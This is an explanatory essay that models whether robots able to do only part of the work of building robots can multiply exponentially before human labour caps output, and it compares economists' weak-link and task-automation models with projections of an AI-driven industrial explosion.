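# Can Partially Capable Robots Multiply Exponentially Before Human Labour Limits Them?

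## Robots that build robots with human help

A self-replicating production system is a set of machines that can make more of the same machines. No industry works this way without people. Denain and Rivière note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, that robotic arms already help to manufacture other robots. But people still mine the ore, run the mills, build the factories and fix whatever breaks.

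Robots that need human help to build more robots might still multiply. If robots can do 60 per cent of the work of making a robot, each new robot adds to the labour available for the next batch. But each robot in that batch also needs some human work, and the number of people is more or less fixed. Whether the number of robots can grow exponentially, and for how long, depends on how much work it takes to build a robot and how much of that work only people can do. It also depends on how long machines take to produce other machines, and on the supply of factories, parts and raw materials.

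### What replicates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how fast automated industry could grow, describes self-replication by a whole array of machines in a set of factories. Some machines make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and the array can be reproduced only by the group. The note considers it improbable that a single robot would assemble a copy of itself. Ordinary industry already works this way. The machine-tool industry, for example, uses lathes, foundries and an electricity supply to make new lathes, which no lathe could make alone.

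So self-replication belongs to a supply chain, and a supply chain can have it in part. A group of factories might make everything it needs except chips, or do all its own work except repairs, and get the missing piece from outside. (Engineers who design replicators call the fraction that a system supplies for itself its closure.)

Making robots requires many other industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts based on US government statistics, starts with the robots and the computer chips that would replace human workers. The chips need fabrication plants, which need refined silicon and a range of machine tools and dies. Everything needs energy, and roads and bridges for transport. The series leaves out waiters, doctors and lawyers, because making robots does not require them. It estimates that if such an economy did nothing but grow as fast as possible, construction would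 make up almost 20 per cent of output, machinery 17 per cent and robot manufacturing only 1.4 per cent.

### One humanoid, traced back to the mine

In the last stage of making a humanoid robot, workers fit finished parts together. The US firm Agility Robotics does this at its RoboFab factory, where it plans to employ 500 people and make 10,000 robots a year. That is 0.05 worker-years per robot, or about 100 hours of work. Denain and Rivière suspect that the output target is somewhat high and assume 60 per cent of it, which raises the figure to about 170 hours.

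The parts that arrive at such a factory take far more work to make than that. The most expensive are the actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move the joints. According to McKinsey's April 2026 analysis, *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, actuators make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, which totals roughly $30,000 to $150,000. Sensors account for another 10 to 20 per cent, computers for 10 to 15 per cent, and the frame and batteries for 5 to 10 per cent each.

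An actuator has a supply chain of its own. Its motor spins fast with little force, so it needs a gearbox to trade speed for torque, and a humanoid contains 20 to 40 of these. Gearbox makers work to tolerances of micrometres, using dedicated tooling and measuring equipment that other firms build. Many joints also need force sensors, which technicians must calibrate, and McKinsey finds little automation in that trade. The motor needs strong permanent magnets, which are made with refined rare-earth metals, and China accounts for about 69 per cent of the mine output of these metals. Japan supplies 25 per cent of precision bearings and Germany 20 per cent, according to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*.

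Further back in the supply chain, industries depend on each other's products. Making machinery takes steel, for example, and making steel takes machinery as well as iron ore, coal and electricity. Statisticians handle these loops with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. From these tables, they can estimate how many jobs a given amount of final output supports along the whole chain.

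Humanoids are too new to appear in these tables. Cars, which use similar materials and components, and industrial machinery are reasonable stand-ins. The figures below come from *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries*, a table by the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank. The last column applies them to a robot that sells for $100,000, counting one job as one worker-year.

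| Stand-in industry | Jobs at the maker, per $1 million | Jobs at suppliers, per $1 million | Maker's share of jobs | Worker-years per $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 0.50 | 4.71 | 10% | 0.52 |
| Motor vehicle parts | 2.03 | 4.26 | 32% | 0.63 |
| Industrial machinery | 2.83 | 4.38 | 39% | 0.72 |

If humanoids resemble cars, the firm that puts its name on the robot does about a tenth of the work of making it. That share would fit a firm that buys its actuators ready-made. Most robot makers now design and build much of the actuator themselves because they lack suppliers, so the machinery row may be a closer match for them. Even then, the maker's share includes the work of engineers and office staff as well as assemblers. A company could therefore replace every assembler with a robot, and people would still do most of the work, perhaps nine-tenths of it.

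These numbers are rough. They describe US workplaces, while much of a humanoid comes from Asia, and they tie labour to price, so a robot that sold for $30,000 would appear to need less than a third as much work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also took down the tables in its *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* on 6 February 2026 because they derive from data containing an error, according to a notice on the page. Still, the error would have to be enormous for final assembly to be most of the work.

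### The quantities of a simple model

Six quantities are enough to describe robots and people making robots together. The robot stock, R, is the number of working robots, all of which help to produce robots in the simple model. The labour content, w, is the number of worker-years needed to make one robot, including all upstream work in the supply chain. The stand-ins above suggest 0.5 to 0.7 worker-years for a $100,000 machine.

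The capability share, f, is the fraction of that work that robots can do, from raw materials to final test. The human share is the remainder, 1 − f. Both shares include work that isn't manual. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that only a third of the tasks in the occupations a self-reproducing industry needs require movement and dexterity. If the software that directs the robots counts as part of them, a program that takes over a plant's paperwork raises f, just as a better gripper does.

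H is the number of people working on robots anywhere along the chain, and p is the number of people it would take to do what one robot does in a year, at the tasks it can do at all. *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets p at about 4, mainly because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them. Forethought gets 6, from a factor of three for working day and night and a factor of two for working better than the average person. Both figures assume that very capable AI controls the robots. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd compares the dexterity of present robots to that of a toddler. A robot that is slow and often stuck may well have a p below 1.

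The last parameter is the retirement rate, δ, the fraction of the stock that wears out or is scrapped each year. Industrial equipment generally loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year. At a retirement rate of 15 per cent, a stock of a million robots needs 150,000 replacements a year to stay the same size.

Suppose the industry builds 100,000 robots in a year, with w = 0.5, f = 0.6 and p = 4. This takes 50,000 worker-years of labour. Robots do 30,000 of these, which takes 7,500 robots, and people do the other 20,000. Doubling output would take 15,000 robots and 40,000 people. The industry can draw the extra 7,500 robots from the 100,000 it has just built, but the extra 20,000 people have to come from elsewhere. Without them, output stays at 100,000 robots a year unless f rises or people get more done in a year.

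Under full automation (f = 1), each robot contributes p worker-years of labour a year. Since p divided by w is 8, that is enough labour to build eight more robots a year. Nobody expects growth that fast at the start, because robots also need machines, buildings and materials to work with. But once robots can do everything, growth is limited by something other than labour.

### Three kinds of growth

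Growth is linear when the stock of robots rises by the same number every year. Ignoring wear, this happens when a fixed human workforce does a fixed share of the work. Growth is exponential when the yearly addition is proportional to the stock, as it would be if robots did all the work. The doubling time then stays constant. Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. The table starts each kind of growth with 1,000 robots. In the last column, the stock doubles in the first year, triples in the second, and so on.

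| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 16,000 | 120,000 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 32,000 | 720,000 |

After one year the three are identical, so a short burst of rapid growth is poor evidence of which kind is under way.

Growth could be faster than exponential if robots became easier to make. Forethought reasons that, resource limits aside, a fully automated robot industry would grow at a constant rate if technology did not change, but that this rate would double if robots became twice as easy to make. From the way costs have fallen in other industries as output rose, Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double between one and five times before that happened. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu,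 2023) makes a related argument for the economy as a whole. A workforce of AI systems can expand as capital does, which could restore increasing returns to scale, where doubling every input more than doubles output. A rising f can also make growth faster than exponential for a time, but only until f reaches 1.

### Who pays for the curve

A product can multiply exponentially without contributing to its own manufacture. During the Second World War, US output of synthetic rubber went from no growth to growing more than fourfold a year, because the government paid people to build plants. Solar panels are a slower example. Their cost fell by about 20 per cent with every doubling of production, according to Todd. Cheaper panels attract more buyers and so more investment, which creates a feedback loop through customers and investors.

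The current growth in humanoid robots depends on human labour. Denain and Rivière estimate that output doubled every six months to reach about 16,000 robots in 2025, but they distrust the trend because it starts from almost nothing and many buyers want the robots for research or publicity. In their projections, they mostly leave out robots building robots and assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers run everything. They expect robots building robots to matter only after many capable robots are in use.

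The number of people at work helps distinguish growth driven by investment from growth driven by robots, which can look the same on a chart of robots per year. When investment drives growth and f stays constant, H has to rise in proportion to output. At w = 0.5, ten million robots a year would occupy five million people along the supply chain if no robots helped, although Denain and Rivière estimate that the assembly plants would need only 40,000 to 120,000 of them. When robots drive growth, H rises more slowly than output or stays level. The two kinds of growth also respond differently when the money stops. Wartime production in the United States fell sharply once the government no longer needed it, whereas a fully automated industry could draw new machines and new labour from its own output for as long as its owners chose to reinvest.

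In practice, the first process would probably lead into the second. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects that if AI could do the cognitive work that people do, the first result would be an investment boom. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Robot output would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. While the robot stock is small, nearly all new robots are ones that investors pay people to make. The robots' own contribution grows with R, and it eventually exceeds the rest if f gets high enough.

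There are four main views on how much automation is enough for robots to multiply exponentially. The first is that human labour limits growth until automation is almost complete, because even a small human share of the work ties output to the number of people available. The second is that partial capability is enough as long as the human share keeps falling. Binder argues that if people must do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and by then engineers will probably have automated the last tasks. The third is that growth is limited by the time machines take to reproduce themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates about a year per doubling with present methods, and a later part of the series estimates four to eight months with better ones. The fourth is that factories, precision components and raw materials run short well before the supply of workers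 or the reproduction time of machines becomes a limit.

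## The view that human labour is the limit until automation is almost complete

If every new robot needs a week of work from a human electrician, a thousand electricians can finish about 50,000 robots a year, however many machines are available for the other work. People who hold the first view think human labour limits robot production as a whole in the same way.

### A model in which robots never learn new tasks

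Suppose that the capability share f stays fixed. People can do every task in the supply chain, and robots can do only the fraction f of the work. At first, robots are scarce and there is work for all of them. Some people even do tasks that a robot could do, because there aren't enough robots yet. The labour available in a year is pR worker-years from robots and H from people, and each new robot takes w worker-years, so

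output = (pR + H) / w.

A fraction δ of the stock wears out each year. Subtracting it gives the growth of the stock:

robots added per year = (p/w − δ)R + H/w.

The last term, H/w, is the number of robots that people would make without help from robots. It dominates while there are few robots. As R rises, the other term outgrows it, so the growth rate of the stock tends to p/w − δ and growth becomes very nearly exponential.

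This lasts only as long as robots can find work to do. They can do at most the fraction f of the total, so pR can't be more than f(pR + H). Rearranging gives the condition

pR ≤ H × f / (1 − f).

When pR reaches that value, people have left every task that robots can do, and all H of them work on the human share. One robot needs (1 − f)w worker-years of human work, so output stops at

maximum output = H / ((1 − f)w).

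After that, more robots do not raise the rate of production. The stock keeps growing for some years because the industry still builds more robots than it scraps, but it levels off at H/((1 − f)wδ), where the industry scraps robots as fast as it builds them.

Without robots, H people would make H/w robots a year. Robots that can do a fraction f of the work can therefore raise output by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f). That factor is 2 if robots can do half the work and 10 if they can do nine-tenths.

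### A million people

In one example, the workforce is one million people (H = 1 million), each robot takes one worker-year to build (w = 1) and does as much work as one person (p = 1), and 10 per cent of robots are retired each year (δ = 0.1). The robot stock starts at zero and its growth rate tends to 90 per cent a year, so it eventually doubles about every nine months.

With f = 0.9, when the industry starts up, people make robots at a rate of a million a year. After one year there are 1.6 million robots and output has risen to 2.6 million a year. After two years there are 5.6 million robots and output is 6.6 million a year. Output reaches the human limit about five months later, when nine million robots and a million people together make ten million robots a year.

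| Capability share (f) | Human limit binds after | Robots at work by then | Maximum output per year | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 years | 1 million | 2 million | 20 million |
| 0.9 | 2.5 years | 9 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 0.99 | 5 years | 99 million | 100 million | 1 billion |

Ten years after the start, the industry with f = 0.9 has about 57 million robots, but only nine million of them are making robots. The others can do different jobs, if any suit them, but in the robot industry they would be idle until people finished the human share of the work.

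The times in the table are the shortest possible, because labour is the only input in this model. A real industry would also have to wait for factories and machine tools. The output figures are more reliable, though they depend on w. They would be 40 to 100 per cent higher if w were 0.5 to 0.7 worker-years, as US industry data suggest for a $100,000 robot.

More productive robots get the industry to its limit sooner but don't raise that limit, because p doesn't appear in the formula for maximum output. If each robot did the work of four people, the industry with f = 0.9 would reach its limit in seven months instead of two and a half years, but output would still stop growing at ten million a year.

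Robots that work very slowly or unreliably may never reach the human limit. If p is 0.05, a robot does a twentieth of a person's work. Over an average life of ten years it contributes half a worker-year of labour, but making its replacement takes a full worker-year. Even if f is 0.9, the stock then levels off at 20 million robots, with output at two million a year, a fifth of what the human limit would allow. Exponential growth requires p/w to be greater than δ, and robots that are slow and often stuck could fall below that threshold.

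### Why the last few per cent count for so much

The factor 1/(1 − f) rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Maximum output doubles when robots go from doing none of the work to doing half of it, and it also doubles when their share goes from 98 to 99 per cent.

Robots could take over every job at a humanoid maker, from assembly to accounts, without doubling robot output even once. If the maker does a tenth of the total work, as carmakers do, the same number of people along the supply chain could make 11 per cent more robots. If it does 39 per cent, as in industrial machinery, they could make 64 per cent more.

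Robots' own labour can double output a little more than three times at f = 0.9, between six and seven times at 0.99, and about ten times at 0.999. At f = 1, the number of doublings is unlimited. In this sense, growth has to wait until automation is almost complete.

It also makes the limit hard to forecast. If the human share is known only to be between 1 and 3 per cent, maximum output could be anywhere from 33 to 100 times what people could make alone. A survey of tasks is unlikely to be accurate enough to narrow that range much, because the people conducting it would have to be sure they had left nothing out.

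### Weak links

Economists make a more general version of this argument. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, this is largely why economists expect much less growth from AI than AI researchers and executives do.

The fullest statement of this view is *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). In their model, producing anything requires a range of tasks, and firms do each one with either labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are "weak links", because doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one task can substitute for another. At σ = 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, as in the simple model of robots and people. At any σ below 1, output is finite if even one task is in finite supply.

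In its plainest form, with Yᵢ standing for the amount of task i that gets done, their formula for total output Y is

Y = (sum over all tasks of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The arithmetic is easy at σ = 0.5, where both exponents become −1. If an industry has two tasks and does 10 units of each, output is 1/(1/10 + 1/10), or 5. If a machine then does an infinite amount of one task, that task's term in the sum vanishes and output rises to 1/(1/10), or 10, so even infinite productivity at half the tasks only doubles output.

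Jones and Tonetti's best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If firms could have substituted all that computing power for other inputs, they would presumably have spent a growing share of their income on it. But information technology's share of US business income fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also draw on studies of how easily firms substitute machines in general for labour, most of which find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits, because the studies include cases where firms automated new tasks, and they settle on σ = 0.3.

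At that value, if cognitive tasks account for a third of GDP, doing all of them with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth. The gain is very sensitive to σ. It would be 50 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 240 per cent at σ = 0.75.

However, this calculation leaves everyone else's work as it was, and the office workers whom machines replace don't go and do something else. In the simple model of robots and people they do, and the whole factor of 1/(1 − f) comes from people moving to the work that robots can't do. Jones and Tonetti allow for such moves elsewhere in their model. If people are equally good at all tasks and machines do an unlimited amount of the automated ones, output per worker rises by

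(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1−σ)),

where f is now the fraction of tasks that machines do. At σ = 0 this is exactly the 1/(1 − f) of the simple model. At σ = 0.3 and f = 0.9 it comes to 27 instead of 10. The simple model is therefore the stricter of the two, and economists who believe in weak links have no reason to expect a lower limit than it gives for the same f.

### Two per cent a year

To estimate how much automation had contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti needed the fraction of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that an industry has always needed, such as attaching tyres or managing the factory, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one by a given year. They then averaged the estimates across tasks. They call this their one "heroic measurement" in their January 2026 slides.

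By this count, people's share of the tasks in US private business fell from 67 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2023, with machines doing the rest. The human share shrank by 1.7 per cent of its size each year. Jones and Tonetti round this to 2 per cent, so in a typical year machines take over about one in 50 of the tasks that people still do.

They also asked what would have happened if automation had stopped at some date while the machines already in use kept improving at their actual pace. This is the closest thing in economic history to a test of a fixed f, although it is a calculation and not an experiment. If no new tasks had passed to machines after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from adding workers or equipment. The table gives their results by industry and the time the human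 share takes to halve at each rate.

| Industry | Human tasks automated per year | Time for human share to halve | Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business (from 1950) | 1.7% | 41 years | 87% |
| Agriculture (from 1950) | 2.0% | 35 years | 28% |
| Motor vehicles (from 1987) | 2.4% | 29 years | 57% |
| Software (from 1987) | 3.2% | 22 years | 50% |
| Computers (from 1987) | 4.2% | 17 years | 20% |

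Motor vehicles are the closest of these to robots. If the human share in robot production fell at the same 2.4 per cent a year, the maximum output of a workforce of constant size would double every 29 years. This is exponential growth, but much slower than people usually mean when they talk about robots multiplying.

The measurement may not be reliable enough to support that conclusion. It relies on a language model's estimates of, for example, how a factory mounted windscreens in 1957, which Jones and Tonetti haven't yet had historians check. In the January version of their paper, they describe ChatGPT as the key weak link in their results. The later version shows that if tasks had passed to machines at half the estimated rate, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people in private business would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. There would then be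 little sign that stopping automation in 1950 would have caused any economic loss.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that the next tasks to be automated take more labour, on average, than the rest. They justify this by Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard, such as mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, while walking, seeing and handling objects tend to be hard. The assumption is a reasonable guess, and they point out that other researchers could test it.

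### What the economists project

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate the future with a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, and the machines take over more tasks, including some research tasks, which makes new ideas come faster. They run the simulation at two speeds.

In the slow case, AI continues the historical pattern of US private business. Economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6 per cent in 2030 and approaches 10 per cent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income means that the equations no longer describe a possible economy. Even in the fast case, growth doesn't become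 explosive until the last weak links are automated.

The estimates have changed considerably within a year. In January, with σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti projected incomes 19 per cent above trend in 2060 in the slow case. Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show higher growth in the fast case than the March paper does. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical reply from July, gives the revised figure as 13 per cent in 2040 and σ as 0.2.

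Jones and Tonetti model a case in which people must do 3 per cent of tasks for ever. Growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, their guess at how quickly people get better at their own work. Similarly, once human labour limits robot output in the simple model, that output can rise only as fast as the workforce grows or people get more done. But in Jones and Tonetti's slow case, the path with 3 per cent of tasks left over looks the same for the next 75 years as the path with full automation, so the speed of automation matters far more over that period than whether it is ever completed.

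Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He still accepts that AI capabilities will continue to grow very rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises his essay on the subject. His example of delay is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

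### Physical work as the bottleneck

Other economic work tries to define exactly which tasks can hold an economy back. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, gave a definition in 2025, and *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) restates it. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without bound unless either the amount of that task or the value of doing a little more of it also grows without bound.

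The human share of robot production fits the definition because, with f fixed, making an unlimited number of robots requires an unlimited amount of human work. A task can also be a milder bottleneck. If more of everything else can always raise output a bit, production keeps growing while people do the same amount of work, but an extra hour of their work becomes enormously valuable.

Restrepo assumes that computers could do any human task given enough computing power, so machines eventually take over all bottleneck work as computing power keeps growing. Bara changes this assumption for physical tasks, which may need far more computing power than mental ones because of Moravec's paradox. A few may be impossible to automate. If replacing people at a physical bottleneck would take more computing power than will ever exist, people go on doing that work.

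In Bara's numerical example, half a million full-time workers share a mental task and a physical one. Replacing an hour of mental work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as many. Computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22 per cent annually. Computers can take over the mental task after 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92.

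The gap of 80 years comes entirely from the assumed factor of ten million and the assumed growth rate. If computing power doubled every year, computers could take over the physical task after 27 years. Bara calls the parameters rough, and the high computing requirement for physical work partly reflects detailed physics simulations. Developers mostly run those while training a robot's software, which they can then copy to any number of robots, so it seems wrong to count that computing towards every hour of work. An infinite requirement is even harder to defend as a physical limit, because people do these tasks with an ordinary body and brain. The example shows that physical work could be automated decades after mental work, but not how likely that is.

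Bara's example is also poor evidence for a low limit on growth. It assumes that the two kinds of work substitute for each other fairly easily (σ = 1). Between the two dates, computing power grows ten-million-fold and total output grows about 3,000-fold, while people still do all the physical work. Substitution is probably harder in robot production, since extra planning will not produce a gearbox if nobody grinds the gears. But the example shows that an economy can grow greatly while people remain indispensable to it.

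### How low is the limit?

In the simple model, human labour limits output as long as f, w and H stay fixed, but that limit can be far above current output. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A million people working with robots at f = 0.9 could make ten million a year, 625 times as many, so output could double more than nine times before reaching the limit.

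Robots' own labour would account for only part of that increase. At one worker-year per robot, a million people could make a million robots a year without robots' help, so hiring would account for about six of the doublings and the robots' labour for the other three. Those three are still worth having. Jones illustrates weak links with a chain of 20, where making 17 of the links infinitely strong may have only modest effects. If the links are 20 equal tasks in making robots, and people move from the 17 automated tasks to the other three, output rises nearly sevenfold. An economist who studies national income over decades can fairly call a single increase of that size modest if it takes 50 years, but "modest" would be an odd word for it if a robot industry achieved it in five.

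Erdil and Besiroglu discuss the same objection for the whole economy. Regulation, or a taste for things made by people, could keep large areas of work from being automated. They consider this a relatively weak argument against explosive growth, because output could still rise massively before human labour limited it. Growth of this kind is temporary, but a tenfold or hundredfold rise would be larger than any that most industries ever see.

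Another difficulty is that the economists' weak links belong to the whole economy, and robot production needs only part of it. Jones and Tonetti name some jobs that people may keep for several decades:

- helping a patient with dementia through a confused night
- rewiring a renovated building
- running a kindergarten class
- negotiating a delicate business deal
- playing professional sport

Bayesian Investor doubts that industrial expansion needs tasks such as dementia care and sport, and that seems right. A robot industry could manage without kindergartens for quite some time, but it would still need wiring in its factories and somebody to negotiate with its suppliers. Narrowing the list of tasks removes some bottlenecks but leaves others, so the average human share for the US economy may be too high or too low for a robot industry.

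Bayesian Investor mainly objects to the rate of 2 per cent a year, because past automation required a special machine for each job, whereas a general-purpose robot could learn many jobs. The industry data behind the estimate end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect this change. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will match a typical person at general labour by around 2030. After that, any remaining weak links would be things like energy, and σ for human tasks would no longer matter.

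The point about special machines is good, and data from a world without general-purpose robots probably couldn't refute it. The date is much less certain, because it relies on a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the research institute METR. Those are largely software tasks. The reply asserts that the trend extends to physical work but gives little evidence for this, and Moravec's paradox is a reason to expect that it doesn't.

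So both sides could accept the factor of 1/(1 − f) and still disagree about robots. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines start by taking over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year in the slow case and about 4 per cent in the fast case. As a result, the economy is growing at 2.5 per cent in 2075 in the slow case, but at nearly 10 per cent in 2040 in the fast one. Neither case holds f fixed, and general-purpose robots might conceivably bring a rate of 20 or 30 per cent a year, which is far higher than any in their data.

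## The view that partial capability is enough while the human share keeps falling

The limit of 1/(1 − f) holds only while f is fixed. Whenever robots learn another task, the people who did it can move to the remaining work. Binder relies on engineers to automate the last task in 20 before it holds up production. If engineers keep automating tasks in time, the robot stock can grow exponentially even though there is always something robots can't do.

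### The smaller of two rates

Let the human share, 1 − f, shrink at a rate λ a year, and let the number of people working on robots grow at a rate n. Both are continuous rates, so a share that shrinks at 0.69 a year halves every year. Human labour limits output to H/((1 − f)w). With w constant, the top of this fraction grows at n and the bottom shrinks at λ, so

growth of human-limited output = λ + n.

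The robots' own labour sets another limit. While people have time to spare, the stock grows at close to p/w − δ. If λ + n is higher than that, robots stay scarce and the stock can't grow any faster, however quickly they learn new tasks. If λ + n is lower, robots catch up with the human limit and some of them stand idle, and output then grows only as fast as people can get through their part of the work. In the long run, therefore,

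sustained growth = the smaller of p/w − δ and λ + n.

The present value of f doesn't appear in this rule because it affects how many robots the industry can make, but not how fast that number grows. With the same workforce, an industry at f = 0.9 can make five times as many robots as one at f = 0.5. If the human share halves every year, the industry at 0.5 reaches 0.9 in 2.3 years. If the share falls at λ = 0.02 a year, this takes 80 years. A high f today therefore matters a lot when automation is slow, but very little when it is fast.

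Hiring can raise n only briefly, because a workforce of one million that doubled every year would reach a billion people after ten years. The human share can keep halving without ever reaching zero, so only λ can sustain rapid growth.

Engineers can also make robots easier to build. The human work in each robot, (1 − f)w, limits output, so a design that takes half as much work of every kind raises the human limit as much as robots taking over half of the tasks people still do. That design also doubles p/w, which a rise in f does not.

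### Four paths from the same start

Suppose again that a million people make robots, with w = 1, p = 1 and δ = 0.1, so that robots' labour allows growth of 90 per cent a year. There are no robots at the start, f starts at 0.5 and the workforce stays constant. The table gives yearly output and the robot stock for four possible paths of f.

| Path | Output in year 5 | Output in year 10 | Robots in year 10 | Output after year 10 |
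|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share halves every year | 64 million | 2 billion | 2.6 billion | Doubles every year |
| f rises in a straight line to 1 in year 10 | 4 million | 75 million | 74 million | Doubles every nine months |
| Human share halves every year until f = 0.95, then f stalls | 20 million | 20 million | 108 million | Stays constant |
| Human share shrinks at 2 per cent a year | 2.2 million | 2.4 million | 14 million | Doubles every 35 years |

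On the halving path (λ = 0.69), the human work needed per robot halves every year, from about 1,000 hours at the start to about one hour after ten years. The supply of robots limits output for almost three years. After that, human labour is the limit, but the output it allows doubles every year, so growth is exponential even though people are indispensable throughout.

When the human share falls in a straight line, growth is slow for most of the decade. Maximum output takes five years to double, then two and a half years, then 15 months, because each new task that robots take over is a larger fraction of what people still do. λ therefore rises from 0.1 at the start to 1 when a year is left, and keeps rising after that. Many robots are idle in the meantime. In year 5, the industry has 11 million robots but can use only three million of them to make more. The idle robots go to work as the limit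 rises, and between four and five months before the end of year 10 the industry is using them all. From then on, human labour is no longer the limit, although people still do about 2 per cent of the work. After full automation, the machines can reproduce without people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, associates this with a permanently higher growth rate.

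If f stalls at 0.95, output levels off at 20 million robots a year and the stock at 200 million. A count of robots in year 10 would still put this industry ahead of the one on the straight line, even though this one has stopped growing and the other is about to start doubling every nine months.

If the human share shrinks by 2 per cent a year, roughly Jones and Tonetti's estimate for past automation, the number of robots would double about every 35 years. At that rate, only 12 per cent of the robots would eventually be needed to make more robots, leaving the rest free for other jobs.

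The model shows how much time Binder's argument allows, although none of these figures is a forecast. If f starts at 0.95 and the stock grows at 90 per cent a year, robots and people reach the 20-fold limit in a little over three years. If machines can at best double every year, reaching the limit takes about four years, and if doubling takes three years, it takes more than 11. Slower growth therefore helps this argument, because it gives engineers longer to automate the last twentieth of the work.

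### Steady growth without full automation

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones study a more general form of the halving path in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They assume that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. A fixed number of people then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks and do more of each. In their simulation, growth settles at a constant rate while the automated fraction approaches but never reaches 100 per cent.

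If automation is the only kind of technical progress, their equations imply that output per person eventually grows at

λ / (1 − σ).

When tasks have to be done in fixed proportions (σ = 0), the growth rate is λ, as in the model of robots and people. A λ of 0.02 then gives a doubling time of 35 years. At σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, the same λ gives growth of 2.9 per cent a year and a doubling time of 24 years. So if firms can substitute robots' work for some of people's work, λ can be slightly lower for the same growth rate.

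The value of σ could itself change as robots improve. *GATE* (2025), another model of economy-wide automation, also uses a constant to describe how human and AI labour combine. The paper calls this quite simplified and expects the real pattern to be richer and to change over time.

Aghion and colleagues also find that the outcome depends on how quickly machines take over tasks relative to the rate of investment. If they take over quickly enough, human labour gradually stops mattering, and growth depends on how fast the economy can add machines. This is another form of the rule of the smaller rate. In the paper's example of slower automation, people keep about two-thirds of total income even as the fraction of tasks they do falls towards zero. Their work stays expensive because it is scarce and everything else depends on it.

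The model takes the pace of automation, λ, as given. Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't know enough to work out this pace from the amount of research that firms do. The model therefore shows that exponential growth follows if λ is constant, but not that λ will be constant.

### What a ceiling does to growth

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI and economic growth, the fraction of all tasks that AI can do depends on the largest training run so far. The model measures a run in effective FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations adjusted for improvements in software. The fraction rises as developers train AI systems with more computing power, and a large enough run makes full automation possible.

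*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a summary of a longer paper for economists, adds a ceiling to this model. Automation proceeds as before until it reaches the ceiling, then stops forever. The table gives the effect on gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

| Most tasks that AI can ever do | Double-digit growth begins | Double-digit growth ends | Peak growth per year |
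|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | – | 6% |
| 40% | 2044 | 2049 | 12% |
| 60% | 2038 | 2048 | 23% |
| 80% | 2038 | 2052 | 44% |
| 90% | 2038 | 2072 | 60% |
| 95% | 2037 | 2084 | 71% |
| 99% | 2037 | 2100 | 81% |
| 100% | 2037 | Never | 85% |

In the long run, the economy grows only as fast as productivity in the task that improves most slowly, so any ceiling on automation below 100 per cent eventually brings growth back down. But a ceiling of 90 per cent lowers the peak growth rate by only 25 percentage points and leaves more than three decades of very rapid growth. That growth begins in 2037 or 2038 for every ceiling of 60 per cent or higher. The ceiling makes little difference while automation is still advancing.

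These figures are for the whole economy, not just robot production. Robot production could grow far faster than the economy, or more slowly if physical tasks are the ones above the ceiling.

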